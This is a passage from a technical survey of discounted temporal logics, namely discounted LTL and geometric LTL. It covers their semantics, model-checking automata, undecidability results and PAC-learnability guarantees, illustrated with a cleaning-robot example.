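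The theorem is a precursor to learnability results because δ doesn't depend on the MDP. A learner that knew δ could estimate the transition probabilities to that accuracy and plan in the estimated model, as with the simulation lemma that Kearns and Singh had published for rewards a year earlier. The theorem covers every policy that depends only on the current state, because such a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

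The lemma is more useful to a learner because it gives an explicit formula for the error. The robustness theorem shows that a suitable δ exists but not how large it is, so it doesn't by itself determine how many samples are enough.

### Discounting functions in LTL

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) added discounting to linear temporal logic to measure the quality of a system. An ordinary formula such as G(request → F response) is true of both a server that answers at once and one that takes a year. Requiring a response within ten steps would make a response at the eleventh step a complete failure. Any finite set of deadlines has the same defect, because it divides the future into finitely many zones.

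Their logic allows any discounting function η that strictly decreases and tends to 0. Exponential discounting, η(i) = λ^i, is one example. Another is η(i) = 1/(i + 1), which falls faster at first but has a much longer tail: at step 100 it is about 0.01, while 0.9^100 is 0.00003. Each function η gives a discounted "until", written U_η, with the score

φ U_η ψ = sup over i of min{ η(i) · ψ(i), η(j) · φ(j) for every j < i }.

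"Sup" is the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest. The formula "slow U_η charger" scores η(i) if the robot reaches the charger at step i after moving slowly all the way, and 0 if it speeds on the way or never arrives. The operators F_η and G_η are defined from U_η as in ordinary LTL. "Or" again takes the maximum and "and" the minimum. A system's score for a formula is the lowest score (strictly, the infimum) among all its runs.

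The logic keeps the ordinary "until" alongside the discounted ones, so a formula can discount some delays and not others. The score of G(request → F_η response) depends on how long responses take, regardless of when the requests arrive. With η(i) = 0.9^i, a server that always responds within three steps scores at least 0.9^3 ≈ 0.73. If it takes ten steps just once, it scores 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, even if that happens after a million quick responses.

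Such mixtures can express things that ordinary LTL can't. Suppose the robot returns to its charger forever, but each trip is one step longer than the last. The run satisfies G F charger, but its score for G F_η charger is 0, because the waiting times grow without limit and η tends to 0. The score is positive only if some fixed bound covers all the waiting times, a condition that no LTL formula can express.

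Eleni Mandrali's *Weighted LTL with Discounting* (2012) introduced an earlier discounted LTL, which adds up discounted values instead. With a sum, the score depends on how long a violation lasts. If the robot enters the stairwell at step 10, G_η ¬stairwell with η(i) = 0.9^i scores 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65 whether the robot leaves at the next step or stays forever, because only the worst moment counts. A discounted sum could instead reward every step outside the stairwell, scaled so that the maximum is 1. A single step inside would lower that sum by only 0.1 × 0.9^10, to 0.97, while staying forever would lower it to 0.65. The two scores are therefore the same for irreversible violations.

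Almagor and colleagues point out that Mandrali's logic also replaces the ordinary temporal operators with discounted ones, so it cannot express an ordinary "eventually". Its mathematics is cleaner, however. In *On weighted first-order logics with discounting*, Mandrali and Rahonis (2014) use numbers combined by maximum and addition. They show that fragments of a discounted temporal logic and a discounted first-order logic define exactly the same functions on infinite runs, which extends a fundamental result about the undiscounted logics. This work characterises what the logic can express, but Almagor and colleagues note that Mandrali's original study gives no algorithms for checking systems.

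### From a threshold to an automaton

The usual method in ordinary model checking is to build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, then search for a system run that the automaton accepts. Discounted formulas have infinitely many possible scores, so a direct translation would need infinitely many states. Almagor and colleagues therefore check only whether the system's score is at least a given threshold v.

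Sufficiently late events don't affect whether a run scores above a given threshold. For example, if η(i) = 0.9^i, a run scores more than 0.5 on F_η charger exactly when the robot reaches the charger by step 6, since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. An automaton can check this by counting down through seven waiting states. The number of waiting states depends on the threshold and on how slowly η falls.

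| Discounting function | Waiting states for "score above 0.5" | Waiting states for "score above 0.01" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9^i | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99^i | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999^i | 693 | 4,603 |
| 1/(i + 1) | 1 | 99 |

The last column repeats the effective horizons for ε = 0.01 in the three exponential rows. The same principle applies, but without probabilities or samples.

For nested formulas, the automaton must also track thresholds, so each state stands for an assertion such as "ψ scores more than t from here". Suppose that F_η G_η p must score more than 0.5, again with factor 0.9. If the inner "always" starts now, it needs a score above 0.5, so p must hold for at least seven steps. If it starts at step 6, the discount reduces its contribution to 53%, so it needs a score above 0.5/0.53 = 0.94 and p must hold for at least 27 steps. From step 7 onwards it would need a score above 1, which is impossible,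 so the automaton rejects. Only finitely many assertions can therefore occur.

Assertions with threshold 0, such as "F_η charger scores more than 0", remain difficult because no delay is too long to satisfy them. Almagor and colleagues replace the discounted formula in these assertions with an ordinary one, here F charger. The replacement is exact for runs that end in a repeating loop, but not for every run. For example, the robot with ever longer trips satisfies G F charger although G F_η charger scores 0. The search still gives the right answer because any automaton that accepts at least one run accepts one that ends in a repeating loop.

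The result is a Boolean automaton, one that only accepts or rejects, so existing model-checking tools can work with it. For exponential discounting with rational factors, checking a threshold takes memory polynomial in the length of the formula and the threshold, which puts the problem in the complexity class PSPACE, as with ordinary LTL model checking. The memory grows only logarithmically with the number of states in the system. The same automaton can also be used to determine whether any run exceeds the threshold and to help construct a controller that guarantees it.

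De Alfaro's fixpoint theory could already approximate the values of discounted LTL formulas, since LTL translates into the μ-calculus. But the translation can make the formula exponentially longer, and an approximation can't determine whether a value meets a threshold when the two are exactly equal. The automaton gives an exact answer and works for any discounting function.

### Averages and undecidability

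An engineer might want to trade off two goals by averaging their scores. LTL with an average operator has a model-checking algorithm in PSPACE, and so does LTL with exponential discounting. Almagor and colleagues proved that model checking is undecidable when the logic has both an average operator and discounting, even with only one discounting function.

The proof uses programs that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero. Such programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether they halt. A run can record a program's execution if each command is followed by as many x's as the first counter's value and as many y's as the second's. To check the record, a formula must compare numbers that have no upper bound.

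A discounted "until" turns a count into a score, since "x U_η ¬x" scores η(i) if the run begins with exactly i x's. Suppose that one formula scores η(i) and another scores η(j). Averaging each with the negation of the other, and taking the smaller result, gives

min{ (η(i) + 1 − η(j))/2, (η(j) + 1 − η(i))/2 } = 1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)|/2.

This equals 1/2 if i = j and is lower otherwise, because η never takes the same value twice. Almagor and colleagues use such comparisons to build a formula on which some run scores at least 1/2 exactly when the program halts with both counters at zero.

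The cut-off that made the automaton finite does not help here. With η(i) = 0.9^i, a record that confuses 50 with 51 scores about 0.4997. Larger counts bring the score of a wrong record closer to 1/2, so no event can be ignored, however late it occurs. Multiplying a score by a constant does not cause this problem. Discounted CTL's limited expressive power is an advantage here, since the logic can include averages and still have polynomial-time algorithms for Markov chains.

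### Near-optimal runs and several agents

Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, study how to find a good run of a system, whereas model checking concerns the worst one. A best run may not exist. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel only once, and the formula is G_η F delivery with η(i) = λ^i. If the robot delivers at step n, F delivery is true through step n and false afterward, so the run scores 1 − λ^(n+1). With λ = 0.99, delivering at step 100 scores 0.64 and at step 1,000 scores 0.99996. The robot can always score higher by delivering later, but it scores 0 if it never delivers.

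The cause is the undiscounted F inside a discounted G. If both are discounted, the run's score is the smaller of λ^n and 1 − λ^(n+1). A best run then exists, which delivers at step 68 and scores about 0.5. That is still an odd schedule for a parcel, because "always eventually" is a poor way to request a single delivery.

A system may have no run that achieves the best score, so Nakagawa and Hasuo look for a run that scores within ε of it. For formulas without averages, a binary search over thresholds is enough. Each check halves the interval that contains the best score, so seven checks narrow it to less than 0.01. Averages make the exact threshold checks undecidable, so this method fails. Instead, they build an automaton whose states carry acceptance values between 0 and 1, and use ε to decide which events come too late to matter. Their algorithm works for averages and for any other continuous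 operator whose value never falls when its inputs rise.

It escapes the undecidability result because it allows a margin of error, much as the PAC criterion does with ε, so it never has to make exact comparisons such as telling 0.4997 from 0.5. Its drawback is running time, and the paper's analysis and experiments suggest that averages add substantially to it.

Later work extended discounting to other settings. Jansen's *More Or Less True* extends discounted CTL to continuous-time MDPs. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) adds discounted "until" operators to a logic about what groups of agents can achieve through their choice of strategies. In one example, agents booking flights compete for the last tickets but may also cooperate to get a group discount. The sooner a group achieves its goal, the higher the score.

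### A model in hand

All these algorithms need a complete model as input. Almagor and colleagues, and Nakagawa and Hasuo, assume that the transition graph is known, and their systems have no transition probabilities. De Alfaro and colleagues allow probabilities, but their linear programs require the values of those probabilities. The robustness theorem limits how much the result changes if these values are slightly wrong, but it doesn't provide a way to obtain them. A cleaning robot in a new building has neither the graph nor the probabilities.

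Discounted LTL has proved hard to combine with MDPs, even when the model is known. Littman and colleagues remarked in 2017 that nobody had yet developed algorithms for checking discounted LTL on probabilistic systems, and in 2023 Alur and colleagues still listed as open whether computing a policy for Almagor's logic in an MDP is decidable. The threshold automaton doesn't resolve this because it separates runs above a threshold from runs below it, and a policy that maximises the chance of passing one threshold doesn't necessarily maximise the expected score.

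The logic is also too expressive for an agent that has to learn its environment. It contains all of ordinary LTL, including G ¬stairwell, so the impossibility theorem of Yang, Littman and Carbin applies to it. Alur and colleagues avoid this by discounting every temporal operator.

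## Geometric LTL: requirements that expire at random

Littman and colleagues had already weakened every temporal operator in 2017 with geometric LTL (GLTL), in which each operator applies for a random number of steps instead of having a score that fades. "Eventually reach the charger" becomes "reach the charger before a timer runs out", and "never enter the stairwell" becomes "stay out of the stairwell until a timer runs out".

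After each step, the timer continues with probability λ and expires with probability 1 − λ, like a weighted coin. It therefore survives n steps with probability λ^n, and with λ = 0.99 it lasts 100 steps on average. The number of steps follows a geometric distribution, which gives the logic its name. (The paper writes μ, which is the chance of continuing in its text and the chance of expiring in its tables. Here λ is always the chance of continuing.)

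Ordinary discounted rewards can be read the same way. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a random horizon that is still running at step t with probability λ^t. An agent that receives full rewards until such a horizon ends has the same expected total as one whose rewards shrink by a factor of λ at every step. In GLTL, however, every operator in a formula has its own timer.

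### A penalty that no engineer can set

Littman and colleagues wanted to specify a task once and use that specification in any environment. They argue that rewards can't do this, using the example of a small MDP with two routes to a goal. In the cleaning robot's version, the robot has to reach its charger without touching a wall. One route leads through a narrow doorway, where the robot always scrapes the frame once before reaching the charger. The other leads over a ramp, where the robot slips with probability p and stays wedged against a wall forever. If it doesn't slip, it reaches the charger without touching a wall.

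The requirement is ¬contact U charger. The doorway satisfies it with probability 0 and the ramp with probability 1 − p, so the ramp is the right choice for every p below 1.

Now try to get the same choice from rewards. The robot receives 1 for reaching the charger and −r for every step in contact with a wall, with a discount factor of 0.8. Either route takes two steps, so the values are

doorway: 0.64 − 0.8r
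ramp: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr,

where 4 is the sum 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …, the discounted number of steps that a wedged robot spends against the wall.

| Slip probability p | Penalties r for which the ramp wins |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.053 |
| 0.1 | above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 |
| 0.2 | none |
| 0.3 | below −0.48 |

At p = 0.3, the expected penalty for contact is 1.2r on the ramp and 0.8r in the doorway, so raising r makes the ramp even less attractive than the doorway. Only negative values of r work, which means rewarding the robot for hitting walls. The problem is worse for a more patient robot, because it loses more by being stuck. With a discount factor of 0.99, no positive penalty works once the slip probability reaches 1%.

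A discounted sum counts every wall contact, but the requirement depends only on whether any occur. With one bit of memory recording whether the robot has touched a wall yet, the designer can apply the penalty to the first contact alone. The ramp then scores higher if the penalty r is above 0.8p/(1 − p), which is 0.34 at p = 0.3 and 7.2 at p = 0.9. Some penalty now works for every p below 1, but the designer still has to know roughly how slippery the ramp is to choose a large enough one.

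GLTL removes this dependence because the first contact ends the task as a failure, and reaching the charger afterwards earns nothing. With λ = 0.8, the doorway scores 0 and the ramp scores 0.64(1 − p), so the ramp wins whatever p is. (A later passage in the paper names the other action as the winner, which contradicts its own analysis.)

The environment still matters when routes differ in length. Suppose there is also a perfectly safe detour, and the ramp has p = 0.3. With λ = 0.8, the detour scores higher only if it is at most one step longer than the ramp. With λ = 0.99, it can be up to 35 steps longer. Under ordinary LTL, the detour would score higher at any length. The term "environment-independent" in the paper's title is therefore too strong.

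### Specification MDPs

To find a policy, Littman and colleagues turn the formula into a small MDP, which they call a specification MDP. It has an accepting state, a rejecting state and one or more undecided states. Its transitions depend on the labels of the robot's current state. For a single proposition, it moves immediately to the accepting or rejecting state. Negation swaps those two states. For temporal operators, the transitions also depend on the coin toss that decides whether the requirement expires.

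| Formula | Label of the robot's state | Move of the specification MDP |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬stairwell | stairwell | reject |
| | anything else | continue with probability λ, otherwise accept |
| F charger | charger | accept |
| | anything else | continue with probability λ, otherwise reject |
| slow U charger | charger | accept |
| | slow, not at the charger | continue with probability λ, otherwise reject |
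| | speeding, not at the charger | reject |

Expiry counts as success for "always" and as failure for the other two operators. For example, a robot that has not reached the charger when the requirement expires has run out of time, so it fails.

The planner then works with pairs of an environment state and a specification state. The reward is 1 on acceptance and 0 otherwise, and a run ends when the specification is accepted or rejected. The expected reward is the probability of acceptance, so any standard planning or learning method for MDPs can maximise it.

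On the sloping side of the corridor, where each pass has hazard h, the probability of acceptance equals de Alfaro's discounted safety value, (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λh). An error of η in the estimated hazard changes this value by at most λη/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.99, estimating the hazard to within 0.0001 gives the value to within 0.01. In ordinary LTL, the same error could change the value from 1 to 0. Yang and colleagues listed the learnability of GLTL as an open question in 2021, and in 2023 they proved that it is PAC learnable.

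For a single operator, GLTL gives exactly the same scores as discounted LTL. If the robot first reaches the charger at step n, F charger succeeds when the timer has not expired after n coin tosses, which has probability λ^n. If the robot first enters the stairwell at step n, G ¬stairwell succeeds when the timer has expired by then, which has probability 1 − λ^n. With λ = 0.99, a robot that first enters the stairwell at step 1,000 gets a discounted safety score of almost 1 because the timer has almost certainly expired by then.

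### Two ways to say "and"

GLTL and discounted LTL differ when a formula has more than one operator. For a conjunction, GLTL runs both specification MDPs in parallel, with independent random draws. The conjunction accepts once both have accepted and rejects as soon as either rejects, so on a fixed run its acceptance probability is the product of theirs. Discounted LTL instead takes the smaller of the two scores.

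Suppose λ = 0.99, and the robot reaches the charger at step 50 and first enters the stairwell at step 100. Then F charger scores 0.99^50 = 0.605 and G ¬stairwell scores 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634. The conjunction scores 0.605 × 0.634 = 0.38 in GLTL and 0.61 in discounted LTL.

The 0.38 is the probability that the charger timer lasts at least 50 steps and the stairwell timer runs out before step 100. The 0.61 is the score of the requirement that the run meets less well, here the late arrival at the charger. Discounted LTL doesn't define this score as a probability, but it equals the chance of meeting both requirements if the timers were linked in the most favourable way. A single timer shared by both operators would be the least favourable link. It would have to last at least 50 steps but expire before step 100, which has probability 0.605 − 0.366 = 0.24. Independent timers give a probability between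 these two extremes.

The choice between product and minimum affects what a robot has reason to do. If it could postpone entering the stairwell from step 100 to step 1,000, its GLTL score would rise from 0.38 to 0.60. Its discounted LTL score would stay at 0.61, because with the charger reached at step 50, a violation after step 92 doesn't affect the minimum. Improving performance on either requirement raises the product. The product's weakness is that it depends on how the engineer writes the formula. "F charger ∧ F charger" means the same as "F charger" in ordinary LTL, and the minimum preserves this equivalence. In GLTL the repetition adds a second timer and lowers the score from 0.61 to 0.37.

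Independence is a modelling choice that also appears in other logics with random deadlines. *Policy Synthesis for Metric Interval Temporal Logic with Probabilistic Distributions* (2021) cuts off each deadline's distribution where the remaining probability falls below ε, and assumes events are independent when bounding the resulting error for a conjunction.

Because the states are paired, a policy for the combined MDP can depend on which timers have expired. Once the stairwell timer expires, the safety half of the conjunction counts as accepted, and the robot is no longer penalized for entering the stairwell. If the stairs are a shortcut to the charger, the optimal policy may use them from then on. With λ = 0.99, the probability that the timer has expired by step 100 is 63%. The 2023 definition by Yang and colleagues avoids this because its policies depend only on the history of the environment,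 not on the timers.

### Grids and spoken commands

Littman and colleagues tested the construction on a grid of 25 coloured cells, where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The formula was

(¬blue U red) ∧ F(red ∧ F green),

or "reach red without touching blue, then go to green". The combined MDP had 98 states. In the first grid, the optimal policy kept its distance from blue cells in case of a slip. In the second, a partial wall of blue cells stood between red and green. The agent walked around the wall to reach red, and then straight through it to green, since the ban on blue ends at red. A plain reward function would struggle here, because both red and green would need a positive reward, and the agent might settle at either. These are demonstrations on two tiny, known maps, so they establish that the method works but not how well it scales.

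In *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to translate English commands into GLTL, using more than 700 sentences. For example, "Go through the yellow room to the blue room" becomes F(yellow ∧ F blue). They also ran the system on a real robot. They chose GLTL because ordinary MDP planners can handle it, but acknowledged that it gives up the guarantees and correctness proofs typical of LTL.

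Writing a formula instead of a reward doesn't rule out mistakes. The paper's example for "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" is F blue ∧ ¬G red, but ¬G red only forbids staying in the red room all the time. The intended formula was presumably F blue ∧ G ¬red.

### What a nested formula means

The grid task and the yellow-room command both nest one temporal operator inside another. Alur and colleagues object that GLTL "has unclear semantics for nesting operators". They give no example, but the 2017 construction provides one.

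Take F G charger, which says that the robot eventually stays at its charger forever, and a robot that is there from the start and never leaves. It could hardly satisfy the formula better. But the specification MDP for "always" accepts only when its timer expires, and meanwhile the timer for "eventually" is running too. If the outer timer expires first, the formula fails. At each step, the inner timer expires with probability 1 − λ, and both survive with probability λ², so the score satisfies

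x = (1 − λ) + λ²x, which gives x = 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.99 this score is 0.50, and it tends to 1/2 as λ approaches 1, although the run's value in ordinary LTL is 1. Giving the two operators different factors, a for the outer and b for the inner, fixes this. The score becomes (1 − b)/(1 − ab), the same expression that de Alfaro's two-factor equation gave for a robot alternating between the charger and the corridor. With a = 0.9999 and b = 0.99, the score rises to 0.99.

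Yang and colleagues, including Littman, give a formal definition that covers every nested formula. They translate each GLTL formula into an ordinary LTL formula with one extra proposition e per temporal operator. At every step, e is true with probability 1 − λ, independently of everything else, and when e is true, the operator expires. F ψ becomes ¬e U ψ, which requires ψ to come true before any expiry, and G ψ becomes ψ U (ψ ∧ e), which requires ψ to hold up to and including the step of an expiry. A run's score is the probability that the run, together with the random expiry events, satisfies the translated formula.

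Under this definition, the robot that never leaves its charger scores 1. "Always at the charger" is true at step 0 because the robot will still be there when that requirement's timer expires. "Eventually" is therefore also satisfied at step 0, before its own timer can expire. The outer timer now limits how late the inner requirement may begin, not how long it takes to complete.

The definitions disagree on other runs as well. The table uses λ = 0.99 for every operator.

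| Formula and run | Construction of 2017 | Definition of 2023 | Discounted LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F G charger: at the charger forever | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| F G charger: two stays of 69 steps with one step away between them, then away forever | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| F(charger ∧ F store room): at the charger only at step 50, in the store room only at step 100 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the middle row, discounted LTL counts only the better of the two stays, while the 2023 definition treats the second stay as another chance for the inner timer to expire. In the last row, the 2017 construction discounts the trip from the charger to the store room twice, because both timers are running. *Weakly-Supervised Classifier Learning via Temporal Logic* (Gleyzer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis that Littman supervised, shows this double discounting in an automaton for a formula of the same shape. Each operator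 expires with probability 0.01, so when the automaton reaches the first target, it moves on with probability 0.98, the chance that neither operator expires.

The 2023 definition settles what a nested formula means, though it isn't a reply to the objection, since it appeared about two months earlier. The objection has more force against the 2017 paper, which informally describes nested operators as success at a task within a random period and otherwise defines them only through its transition tables. Anyone who uses GLTL for nested requirements has to say which version they mean, because the same run can score 0.50 or 1.

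Gleyzer also reports a failure with "eventually always", though nesting probably didn't cause it. Gleyzer trained a network to work out which cells of a grid were green, given a path and a formula that the path satisfied. The formula was F G green, and the path crossed four cells before circling among four others. Gleyzer hoped the network would label only the last four green, but it labelled every cell on the path green. Gleyzer suggests that this labelling scored well and was easier to find. It does score higher than the intended one, because "always green" then holds from the start instead of from four steps later. It also scores higher under the 2023 definition and in discounted LTL, for the same reason.

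## The learning guarantee for discounted LTL

In 2023, Alur and colleagues proved a learning guarantee for a restricted version of the 2014 logic by Almagor and colleagues. The restricted version combines scores by maximum and minimum, without the timers of GLTL, so every nested formula has one definite score on each run. It also drops the undiscounted "until" that made the 2014 logic unlearnable, allows only exponential discounting, and requires a discount factor below 1 on every temporal operator. They call this strict discounting.

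### The score of a run

Let φ(i) be the score of φ on the part of the run that starts at step i, so the score of the whole run is φ(0). Five rules define the score.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| p | 1 if p is true at step 0, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 − φ(0) |
| φ ∨ ψ | max{ φ(0), ψ(0) } |
| X_λ φ | λ · φ(1) |
| φ U_λ ψ | sup over i of min{ λ^i · ψ(i), λ^j · φ(j) for every j < i } |

Each operator may have its own λ, with 0 ≤ λ < 1. If every λ were 1, the rules would give ordinary LTL. "And", "eventually" and "always" are defined from these five in the usual way. "And" therefore takes the minimum, the value of F_λ φ is the largest λ^i · φ(i) over all i, and the value of G_λ φ is the smallest 1 − λ^i · (1 − φ(i)) over all i.

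The 2014 logic doesn't discount "next", but the 2023 version does. In ordinary LTL, ¬X p and X ¬p are equivalent, but in the 2023 version ¬X p always scores 1 − λ more than X ¬p. Two engineers who write the same requirement in different ways can therefore get different scores, although the gap is only 0.01 when λ = 0.99.

Giving up the ordinary "always" has larger consequences. With an undiscounted G and a factor of 0.9 on the response, a single ten-step response lowered the server's score from 0.73 to 0.35, however late it occurred. Suppose instead that G has a factor of 0.99, the first request arrives at step 0, and the server answers every other request in exactly three steps. The ten-step response then lowers the score only if its request arrives before step 88, so the requirement now covers only the server's early behavior.

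### Reading off four scores

For formulas with one or two temporal operators, the rules reduce to short expressions.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| F_λ p | λ^n if p is first true at step n, and 0 if p is never true |
| G_λ p | 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n, and 1 if p never fails |
| F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p | the highest value of λ₁^n · (1 − λ₂^m) over all stretches in which p holds for m steps from step n |
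| G_λ₁ F_λ₂ p | 1 minus the highest value of λ₁^n · (1 − λ₂^m) over all stretches in which p is false for m steps from step n |

In the third row, λ₁ determines how much an early start to the stretch matters, and λ₂ determines how much its length matters. If p holds forever from step n, the second bracket is 1 and the score is λ₁^n.

The last row reverses this, because "always eventually p" is the negation of "eventually always not p". Only the worst gap between visits, after discounting, affects the score. With both factors at 0.99, a robot that visits its charger every tenth step, starting at step 0, scores 0.91 for G F charger. If it never returns after its visit at step 250, its score stays the same, because an endless gap starting at step 251 lowers the score less than the first nine-step gap does.

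Alur and colleagues compare this approach with a simpler one, which fixes a finite horizon from the start and uses a version of LTL for finite runs. In that version, G F p and F G p both mean that p holds at the last step. Discounted LTL distinguishes them. If the robot starts at the charger and alternates between charger and corridor, the run scores 0.99 for G F charger and 0.01 for F G charger, with both factors at 0.99. De Alfaro's equation with two equal factors gave about 0.5 for this run.

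### The expected score

Different runs of the same policy can have different scores, so the value of a policy is its expected score,

V(π) = E[ φ(0) ],

where the expectation is over the runs that the policy and the MDP produce.

Two robots can have the same expected score but different probabilities of satisfying the requirement. With λ = 0.99, a robot that always enters the stairwell at exactly step 100 has an expected score of 0.63 for G ¬stairwell. A robot that enters at its first step with probability 0.37, and otherwise never enters, has the same expected score. The first robot satisfies the requirement with probability 0, and the second with probability 0.63.

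Discounting also gives positive scores to requirements that nobody can meet. Alur and colleagues use the formula G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, which would be a contradiction in ordinary LTL, without the discounting. Suppose a robot starts in a room where p holds and can leave once, for a place where p is false forever. If it leaves after k steps, it scores min{ 1 − λ^k, λ^k }. The first term rises with k and the second falls, so the score is highest when they are equal, at k = log 0.5 / log λ. For λ = 0.99, the robot should leave after 69 steps, which scores almost exactly 0.5.

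To do so, the robot has to count to 69, although its surroundings look the same at every step. With λ = 0.999 it has to count to 693, so the memory an optimal policy needs grows with the discount factor. A robot without memory could only leave with some fixed probability at each step. The best such probability gives an expected score of about 0.26, roughly half the counting robot's score.

### The PAC proof

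If two runs have the same labels for the first n steps, their scores for any formula differ by at most λ_max^n, where λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula. The learning guarantee depends on this bound.

This follows from checking each of the five rules. A proposition depends only on the first label, so its score is the same in both runs. Negation leaves the size of a difference unchanged, and taking a maximum or minimum can't increase it. "Next" moves one step along the run, leaving only n − 1 shared labels, but it also multiplies the difference by λ, which makes up for the lost label. "Until" does the same i times for the term that starts at step i, and terms from beyond step n are smaller than λ_max^n.

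The argument covers nested operators without any extra cost. Each step forward in time picks up one factor of λ, whichever operator takes it. The formula's length therefore doesn't affect the horizon, and neither does the MDP. To keep the difference below ε, it is enough that the runs agree for

T ≥ log ε / log λ_max

steps, which is the effective horizon again. For ε = 0.01, T is 459 with λ_max = 0.99 and 4,603 with λ_max = 0.999. If a formula combines a factor of 0.9 with one of 0.999, the larger factor decides, and T is still 4,603.

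Alur and colleagues build their learning algorithm on this bound.

1. Compute T from ε and the discount factors.
2. Unroll the MDP to depth T. A state of the unrolled MDP consists of the robot's current state together with the complete list of labels seen so far. Its transition probabilities are those of the original MDP.
3. After T steps, calculate the formula's score from the list of labels, with every later score set to 0, and pay it as a single reward.
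4. Apply an existing PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards to the unrolled MDP.

The state has to include the labels because the score depends on the past. If a robot is at its charger at step T, its position doesn't show whether it was in the stairwell at step 20.

The resulting policy is within 3ε of optimal for the original requirement. The truncated score may be up to ε too high for the learned policy and up to ε too low for the best one, and learning may add another ε of error. The paper gives 2ε because it counts the truncation error only once. This error doesn't affect the guarantee, since the algorithm can start from a smaller ε. The policy needs to remember at most T labels, so for every ε there is an ε-optimal policy with finite memory.

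No step uses a transition probability. The two-action corridor shows how this is compatible with the impossibility theorem. With λ = 0.99, a policy that always takes the sloping side comes within 0.01 of the best value if the hazard is below about one in ten thousand. The learner then doesn't have to find out which side is safe, because either choice comes within 0.01 of the best value.

The bound must depend on λ_max. The paper's definition allows the bound to depend on the size of the formula, so that size must include the digits of the discount factors. Otherwise, formulas of the same size could have discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, and no single bound would cover them all.

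### How large the unrolled MDP is

A formula with a single proposition has two possible labels per step, so there are 2^T possible histories of length T.

| λ_max | Steps T for ε = 0.01 | Label histories of length T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 128 |
| 0.9 | 44 | about 18 trillion |
| 0.99 | 459 | about 10^138 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | about 10^1,386 |

Adding a second proposition squares the numbers in the last column. Many histories are impossible in a given building, and if the robot can never leave the stairwell, only one history remains for each time of entry. But in general the unrolled MDP grows exponentially in T, and a finite-horizon learner that treats each of the MDP's states as new has no chance of visiting them all. The theorem permits this growth because its definition of PAC learning requires a bound but doesn't require it to be polynomial.

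Much of this burden comes from the construction and is avoidable. The unrolled MDP has an enormous number of states, but its transition probabilities are copied from the original MDP, which has only |S||A| lists of them, one for each state and action. A learner that can sample every action in every state could estimate these lists once and use them for every history. If the absolute errors in each estimated list sum to at most η, the estimated probability of any event within T steps is off by at most Tη/2. With T = 459 and η = 0.00004, the error in every policy's expected score is below 0.01. The number of samples needed for this accuracy grows polynomially in T.

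Planning is harder to make practical because, even with perfect estimates, the planner has to choose an action for every combination of state and history. A practical algorithm has to replace the list of labels with a short summary that is enough to compute the score. For F_λ charger, the summary needs only one bit, which records whether the robot has reached the charger yet. When all discount factors are equal, every formula has a finite summary in the form of an automaton that outputs rewards.

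### Uniform continuity

In the same year, Yang and colleagues extended the argument well beyond discounted LTL by proving that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC learnable. An objective is any rule that gives each infinite run a bounded score. It is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a number H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

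The proof has the same structure. Given ε, we take the corresponding H. We extend each possible H-step history to one infinite run, chosen arbitrarily (for example, by repeating the same state and action forever), and use that run's score as the reward for the history. This changes no score by more than ε. An existing algorithm can then solve the resulting finite-horizon problem on histories. For strictly discounted LTL, H is the T computed above.

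The theorem only requires a property of the score, so a designer who invents a new objective doesn't need to analyse MDPs, policies or algorithms. With finitely many states and actions, every continuous objective is uniformly continuous by the Heine–Cantor theorem. The designer therefore only needs to check, for each run separately, that sufficiently late changes have an arbitrarily small effect on its score.

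Ordinary LTL fails this test. For G ¬stairwell, entering the stairwell after a million steps without a violation still lowers the score from 1 to 0, so no H is large enough. With discounting, the drop after n shared steps is only λ^n.

If an objective takes only the values 0 and 1, scores within 1/2 of each other are equal. An LTL formula is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when the first H steps determine its value for some fixed H, which makes it a finite-horizon formula. So among LTL formulas, uniform continuity is necessary as well as sufficient for the learning guarantee.

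### From samples to computation

A bound on samples doesn't guarantee that a computer can carry out the algorithm, so Yang and colleagues prove a second version for computable objectives. An objective is computable if some program can read a run label by label and print approximations to the run's score, with the n-th approximation accurate to within 2^−n. The program can read only finitely many labels before it prints each approximation, so every computable objective is continuous.

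We can also use the program to find H by running it on every sequence of length H for H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stopping at the first H for which it never tries to read a later label. Every computable objective is therefore PAC learnable, even if C must bound computation steps as well as samples. Strictly discounted LTL with rational factors meets the computability condition because a program can compute the score of the first T labels exactly. The bound can still be extremely large, as the table of histories shows.

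One of the paper's applications is to reward machines. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the labels of visited states and gives a reward on each transition, so the reward can depend on the past. In the paper's example, the machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, provided the agent hasn't stepped into fire on the way. The objective is the discounted sum of these rewards. If no reward exceeds r_max, the discounted rewards from step H onwards add up to at most r_max · λ^H / (1 − λ). This bound goes to 0 as H grows, so reward machines are PAC learnable.

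GLTL takes more work, since its operators expire at random. Yang and colleagues look at the first step at which the timers of all operators expire together. From then on, nothing that the robot does can affect whether the run satisfies the formula. The probability that this hasn't happened within H steps is

( 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) ⋯ (1 − λ_k) )^H

for a formula with k operators, and two runs that agree for H steps have scores that differ by at most this much. The expression goes to 0, so GLTL is uniformly continuous and PAC learnable.

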